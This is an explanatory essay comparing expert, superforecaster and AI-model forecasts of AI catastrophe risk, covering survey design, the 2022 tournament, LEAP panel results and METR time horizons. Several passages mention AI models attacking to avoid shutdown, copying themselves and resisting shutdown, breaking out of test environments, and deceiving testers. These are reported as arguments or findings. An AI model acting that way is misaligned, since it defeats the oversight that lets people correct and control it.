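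Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. The share working in industry was 61% as large among those who answered as among those who didn't, but industry and academic researchers gave the same median. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer, but the opinions of those who did were close to everyone else's. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and respondents who had graduated there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia may have made the overall figure slightly too low.

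Other surveys have reached much narrower groups. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the participants in a forecasting exercise put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Only 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at 10% or more. Epoch AI likens its forecasters to junior AI professionals with opinions common in the AI safety community. Their answers help show what that community thinks, but not what AI researchers in general think.

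The audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 was even more worried. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Even before the talk, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%.

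An event with that title presumably attracts people who already worry about AI, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. But their question also differed from the one in the 2023 survey. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number. Five of the ranges covered probabilities of 20% and above, and one covered everything under 5%, where many of the AI researchers' answers had been. Someone who guesses by picking the middle range will choose 40 to 60%. The audience's high estimates therefore reflect some mixture of who came, what they were told to assume, which ranges they could choose from, and two years of AI progress since the earlier survey.

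### Why specialists may be more worried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) directly compared safety researchers with other AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 (10%) replied. About 9% of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

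On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Respondents agreed more about what to do, since 77% of them thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. He suggests that unfamiliarity with such ideas helps explain the lack of concern, but the same pattern would appear if worried people were more likely to read about AI safety and take jobs in it.

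#### What selection can do by itself

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. Suppose AI researchers' log-odds follow a bell curve centred on −2.94, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of them then give estimates between 1.2% and 19%. The model assumes that the researchers are equally knowledgeable and that their estimates differ only because of temperament or first impressions.

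Now suppose the most worried tenth become safety researchers. On a bell curve, the top tenth are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the centre, so their average log-odds are

−2.94 + 1.755 × 1.5 = −0.31

which corresponds to a probability of 42%. The other nine-tenths average 3.8%. A survey would find that specialists consider the danger about eleven times as likely as other researchers do, although they have learned nothing that the others don't know.

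People choose jobs for the pay, the location or the intellectual interest as well as out of worry. If the correlation between researchers' worry and their inclination to join the field were 0.5 instead of 1, the tenth who joined would still average 16%, more than three times the original 5%.

Selection could also bias AI researchers' estimates downward, as Kestin and Soares note, because people who think AI will be disastrous may refuse to build it. In the model, though, removing the most worried tenth of researchers lowers the average estimate only from 5% to 3.8%. A small specialty that attracts people from one extreme can be very unrepresentative even if their departure changes the larger field little.

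#### What study can do by itself

The rival explanation is that people become worried because they study the arguments. Suppose future safety researchers start at 5% like everyone else, then learn things that are 14 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their odds rise from 1 to 19 to 14 to 19, which is also 42%. A survey taken on a single day would give the same results as under pure selection. But a reader should stay at 5% if selection explains everything, and move to 42% if study explains everything and the specialists have judged the evidence well.

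The Harvard event offers some evidence that exposure to the arguments can raise estimates. After a short talk and a longer discussion in which the moderator raised counterarguments, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

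The newcomers may have changed their minds without learning something true. A skilled advocate can persuade an audience of a false claim, and some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected. Their estimates rose by about six percentage points, much less than the gap between this audience and the AI researchers before anyone spoke. Study probably has some effect, but we can't tell from this evidence how much of the specialists' concern it explains.

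#### How to separate the two

The most informative data would come from asking the same people before and after they specialise. Researchers could survey new doctoral students in AI and survey them again five years later. If selection explains the difference, the students who go into safety will have had high estimates at the start. If study explains it, they will have started out like their classmates and become more worried. The researchers would also have to follow people who leave, because someone who studies the arguments, finds them weak and moves to another subject will be missing from any later survey of safety researchers.

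Random assignment would be a stronger test. When a course on AI safety has more applicants than places, the organisers could admit people by lottery, then compare the estimates of those who got in with the estimates of those who didn't. Since both groups applied, interest in the subject couldn't explain a difference. Field did something similar on a small scale, randomly giving each respondent one of four texts to read: three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. With fewer than 30 people for each text, only a large change would be distinguishable from chance, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for years of study.

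Even a lottery would show only that the course changes people's minds. To find out whether it makes them more accurate, the organisers would have to teach the best arguments on both sides, then test both groups on questions about AI that resolve within a year or two.

### Checks for any survey

- Write down the event, the deadline and anything respondents had to assume. If two surveys differ on any of these, don't treat the gap between their results as a disagreement.
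- Find the median, the mean and the share of people above the alarm threshold. If the threshold lies between the median and the mean, the choice of average will decide the matter.
- Look for impossible combinations, such as a narrow event with a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.
- Find out what respondents saw before they answered, including example risks, earlier forecasts and the ranges they could choose from.
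- Read the original question to make sure that a reported percentage is a probability, and not a share of votes or a score.
- Work out how big a difference in response rates would overturn the result, and see whether people with little interest in the subject gave similar answers.
- If the respondents are specialists, look for evidence of what they believed before they specialised.

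## Comparing experts with superforecasters

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey spent about 15 minutes on it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the year before, specialists and outsiders argued about the same dangers for months and could win money for arguing well. That should have made the outsiders more worried if specialists worry more because they know more, and it might have made some specialists less worried if they worry more only because worried people choose the field. The outsiders did not become much more worried, nor the specialists much less.

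### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these two numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters because 88 answered the AI questions.

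Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For dates after 2030, the organisers used a form of reciprocal scoring, in which participants scored better the more accurately they predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers.

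The median forecasts for AI are given below, where extinction means the world's population falls below 5,000 and catastrophe means more than 10% of people die within five years.

| | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
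| AI extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100. It would fall like this if superforecasters expected the danger to arrive later, but it also falls whenever both estimates grow and the lower one starts close to zero.

Karger told 80,000 Hours that experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%. This agreement is some evidence that the experts don't overstate small probabilities in general. But anyone can look up how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so it reveals little about how either group estimates risks without such records. Past frequencies are much less helpful for estimating the chance of nuclear extinction, which the experts put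 at about 0.5% and the superforecasters at 0.07%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

The groups differed much less on how fast AI would improve than on its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. The experts put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 at 25%, while the superforecasters put it at 2 or 3%.

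In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, up from the 0.225% they had given for extinction by AI in the tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement must have concerned what happens after such AI exists. For someone who has become confident since 2022 that such AI will arrive by 2070, the relevant estimates are 1% and 6% rather than the original 0.38% and 3%.

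In the teams' written summaries, participants who doubted the danger argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. They also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that AI would be so efficient that people would hand over those systems anyway, that it might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once. Most of these points concern logistics, war and politics rather than how AI works.

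Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gives even this change little weight, because the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters.

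Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasters looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes very capable, so it doesn't show on its own that they were reasoning badly.

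The payments rewarded participants more directly for understanding the other side than for agreeing with it, so participants had little reason to change their minds. A participant could win prizes for useful explanations and earn a good reciprocal score by predicting the two groups' answers, without changing their own long-range forecast. A superforecaster who understood why experts said 3% could predict that number, collect the reward and still answer 0.1%.

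The format, mostly written comments on an online platform, didn't help either. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time the details had faded from memory. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

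### Does predicting others well make someone right about AI?

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well on this measure also make more accurate short-range forecasts. If they were also more accurate over 80 years, that would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

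But people often assume that others think as they do, and this could produce the same pattern without any difference in skill. For example, two participants who know nothing about superforecasters might each guess that the superforecasters' median for extinction matches their own estimate, which is 20% for one and 0.001% for the other. The true median is 0.38%, so the first guess is wrong by almost 20 percentage points and the second by less than half a point. Measured as a ratio, however, the second guess is worse, since it is 380 times too low and the first is only about 53 times too high. The link between low estimates and good scores could therefore depend partly on how a score measures error. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, as they would if they assumed that others shared their views.

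The superforecasters' advantage over the experts on this measure also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' answers better. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what the others would say. The top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people, too few to show much about experts in general.

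### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller, more structured study. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The organisers found them through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI.

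Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so these medians do not represent the views of AI experts and superforecasters in general.

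Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to explain the result. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

#### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most and which would mostly be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for years without developing these abilities.

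Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. One reason is that the sceptics saw only about a 1% chance of a positive finding, and the negative finding they expected would barely change their estimates. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% after a positive finding, a negative one would lower it only to (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%)/0.99, or about 0.09%.

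The 5% figure is an average over what each side expects to happen, so a surprise could have a larger effect. AI models that broke out of test environments in 2026 showed part of the behaviour in question, but breaking out is different from copying themselves and resisting shutdown. Several cruxes together might also have a larger effect than one, but the study couldn't measure this because participants didn't say how they would react to combinations of answers.

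The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, though one was whether major powers would go to war, which might set off a race to build AI. The sceptics would have been more persuaded by lethal new technologies, or by AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many milestones in AI ability were weak cruxes for both groups, so rapid progress since 2023 wouldn't have settled much between them without evidence about how AI systems behave.

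Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. This may reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that if people they trust changed their minds, participants would see it as a sign of new evidence.

#### Disagreement about timing

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, or thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm.

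The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. These estimates were closer than before, but the organisers had changed both the deadline and the event, adding the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being to the list of bad outcomes.

Timing probably isn't the whole explanation. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be roughly 2.7%, more than 20 times the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe in that period. So either the sceptics expected this century to be unusually safe, or most of the bad outcomes they had in mind fell short of an existential catastrophe.

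#### Different starting points

The two groups still differed in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction.

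The distrust of long arguments has a simple mathematical basis. If a disaster requires five things to happen, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is only about 3%. But readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the concerned group had described the reverse situation, in which avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance, its probability is only about 33%. Multiplying the steps therefore can't settle which group is right, because the result depends on whether disaster or survival is the outcome that requires several things to happen.

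One of these readers argued that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record was an extremely strong sign that its argument was too weak. The failure is some evidence of that, but how strong depends on how often a sound argument would have persuaded them. Hardly anyone in the tournament changed their mind on any subject. If sceptics would resist a sound argument 90% of the time and an unsound one 99% of the time, their resistance should only slightly lower confidence in the argument. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned group.

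### The expert panel in 2026

Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered its ninth set of questions in May and June 2026. Its catastrophe threshold is the same as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

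| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a reader convinced that progress will be rapid, the experts' relevant estimate for 2050 is therefore 5%, not the headline 2%. But a world with rapid AI progress may also be one where governments have failed to regulate AI, and that failure could account for some of the extra danger. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Alexander illustrates the general problem with an election. If voters throw out a government because the economy is bad, the economy may stay bad under the next one without the new government having caused it. In the panel's written explanations, though, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress also has a direct effect, because it leaves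 society less time to adapt.

The 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't mean that experts have become less worried, because a change in who counts as an expert could easily halve the median. The 12% came from 30 AI specialists in the tournament. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the panel's questions in summer 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

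Superforecasters rated smaller AI disasters as more likely than experts did. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. So the superforecasters' low tournament estimates don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

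It's consistent to expect many small disasters and hardly any enormous ones. Some forecasters on the panel thought that early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts depend on how governments react, so a reader who expects slow or weak reactions has reason to give that catastrophe a higher probability. Both groups gave a 50% chance to one such reaction, that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

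Superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the panel's first wave, superforecasters most often compared AI's likely importance to that of the most important technology of a decade. By the eighth wave, they most often chose "the technology of the century". The share of experts whose leading choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. If superforecasters were too slow to see how important AI would become, their 2022 estimates of its dangers may be too low for the same reason.

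### Are AI models' forecasts independent evidence?

Since September 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has published weekly forecasts by a third kind of forecaster, leading AI models. The models search the web, read sources, and give a probability with a short explanation. At its launch, AIRO used two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

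The 6% is three times the expert panel's 2%, and it deserves some attention because the most capable AI models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Whether it should change a reader's mind depends on how much new information it contains. Companies train these models on human writing, including decades of argument about AI, and the models can look up the latest surveys before they answer. A model that averaged the panel's 2% and Hubinger's 10%, ignoring the difference between the two events, would also arrive at 6%. Nothing suggests that the models did this, but a number produced that way would add no evidence to the original two.

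The four models aren't independent of one another either. If the errors of four forecasters have a pairwise correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of 4/(1 + 3r) independent forecasters. With r at 0.8, which is plausible for models trained on much of the same text, the four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. They could share an error from their common sources even though the wide range at 2050 suggests that they disagree.

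Researchers could test how much the models depend on human estimates by counting how often expert surveys and p(doom) articles appear among the main sources each model lists. They could also run the same models without web access, or with every published risk estimate removed from the search results. If the forecasts then changed a lot, that would show that the models had mostly been repeating human estimates. If the forecasts stayed at about 6%, the test would be inconclusive, because the models might have learned those estimates in training.

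The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that when each model assumed AI abilities would grow faster over six months than it rated as likely, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose about 1.4-fold. These conditional forecasts need more caution than the headline ones. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at "if" questions.

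### Whom to trust

The argument for superforecasters is mainly their record of beating other people at predicting elections, prices and protests. They are also used to thinking in probabilities and have less to lose by changing their minds about AI. A superforecaster who raised their estimate from 0.1% to 2% would give up very little, while a safety researcher who concluded that the danger was tiny would have to give up a career, and perhaps the belief that they had one of the most important jobs in history.

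Superforecasters' track record covers questions that resolve within about two years, and there is little evidence that it extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. They usually start from a *base rate*, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but for AI risk it is hard to decide what counts as similar. The fact that no new technology has ever wiped out humanity suggests a probability close to zero, while the many species that disappeared after a more intelligent one arrived suggest a high probability. Skill at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can choose correctly between these comparisons.

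The argument for relying on domain experts is that they understand how AI works. When a technology changes quickly, past frequencies soon become useless, and the people building it may be the first to notice. An engineer who has seen a model deceive its testers has information that a generalist gets late or not at all. However, the forecast also depends on how governments respond to disasters and how hard it would be to kill people on remote islands. These were among the main points in dispute, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of them.

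A reader can trust the experts on one part of a forecast and the superforecasters on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts reach 12% by multiplying a 40% chance that dangerously misaligned AI exists by 2100 by a 30% chance that society then fails to contain it. The superforecasters reach about 2% by multiplying 10% by 21%. Someone who trusts the experts about AI and the superforecasters about society would multiply 40% by 21% and get 8.4%. This method works only if forecasters publish the parts as well as the total, and it goes wrong if the parts depend on each other, for instance if the experts think containment will fail because of the particular kind of AI they expect.

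Who took part also affects the gap between the groups. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which probably raised the experts' median. But Karger says three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. If both were common, the full populations would be further apart than the participants were.

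Some good forecasters give higher estimates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in consecutive annual contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, chosen by someone concerned about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

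Someone who can't choose between the groups can average their estimates, giving more weight to the group that seems more reliable. Even with a small weight, the higher estimate raises the average considerably. For example, giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight and the experts 20% puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8 × 2.13% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 4.1%, nearly twice the superforecasters' estimate.

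Karger warns that the truth may not lie between the two groups' estimates. Both estimates might be too high, because people may be unable to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, and such events are too rare for anyone to correct the mistake. They could also both be too low if AI is changing faster than either group has understood.

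## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which allows a partial check on whether AI is changing faster than both groups understood. These questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Their forecasts covered about three years, compared with almost eighty for the main extinction forecasts.

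### The 38 tournament questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts matched outcomes about equally well. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

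The superforecasters' record of accuracy therefore gave them no measurable advantage over experts who were answering questions in their own fields.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

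| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', but the rapid improvement of large language models probably explains all four, so the evidence is closer in strength to one result than to four independent ones. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, so that result alone should make a reader who started out undecided between the two sets of forecasts about 79% confident in the experts'. If the four results were independent, their probability ratios would multiply to about 65, and the reader's confidence would rise to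 98%.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI may also partly reflect a tendency to expect too much from the technology in their own field. Climate technology improved more slowly than either group predicted, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but if specialists generally expect fast progress, their forecasts will be more accurate in a field that speeds up than in one that stalls.

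Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This limits what we can learn about catastrophes from the rules' success. A rule that predicts no change gives human extinction a probability of zero, so it will outscore every forecaster who gives a higher probability in each year that extinction doesn't happen.

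Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. A group's median should therefore normally get more weight than any one member's forecast. But taking the median removes only errors that differ from person to person, not an error that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

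#### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate quarter of participants had given much lower estimates of extinction than the least accurate quarter, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates.

This rules out a strong connection but not a modest one. Even with all 169 participants, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and noisy scores make a real correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would show up as 0.15. Only a minority of the questions were about AI, so a participant could do well overall while misjudging AI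 badly.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes is nine times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a no is only 1.09 times as probable under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. A yes would therefore favor the experts much more strongly than a no would favor the superforecasters.

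### A mathematical proof fourteen years before the deadline

In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

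The experts thought this was more likely than not to happen eventually, so they were wrong only about the timing, if at all. If a 60% chance were spread evenly over the years to 2040, about 8% of it would fall before the end of November 2026, giving a probability of about 5% by then. Most of them probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make such an early proof even less likely in their view.

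An early success also looks like stronger evidence of bias than it is. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can resolve before then only if the thing happens. The forecasts of this type that have resolved by 2026 are therefore all successes for AI, even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. A group that made twenty unrelated forecasts like the one about the prize problems should expect roughly one of them to come true this soon. Questions with a fixed date in the near future don't have this problem, because they resolve whether AI does well or badly.

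### How long a task AI can complete

In spring 2026, the panel answered a question of that kind about a measure that the testing organisation METR publishes and describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person takes. The model's *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it an 80% chance of success. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

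When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

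The panel's forecasts look like an extrapolation of the long-run trend. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is the experts' median. But the horizon had recently been growing faster, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the same date. So extrapolation, which beat the individual forecasters in the tournament, requires judging which past period's growth rate to use.

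*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after the May result, it reached about 11 hours by late November, three times what the panel expected for the end of the year. The median expert had expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

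People who follow these measurements closely have missed in both directions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. In March, Cotra, who now works at METR, decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100. If the horizon in November is a working week, or 40 hours, the January forecast was too low and the March one was probably too high, since 40 hours would grow to only about 50 by the end of December at the reported rate.

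#### When the measure runs out

The latest horizons are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the results consistent with the existing trend but could not use them to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

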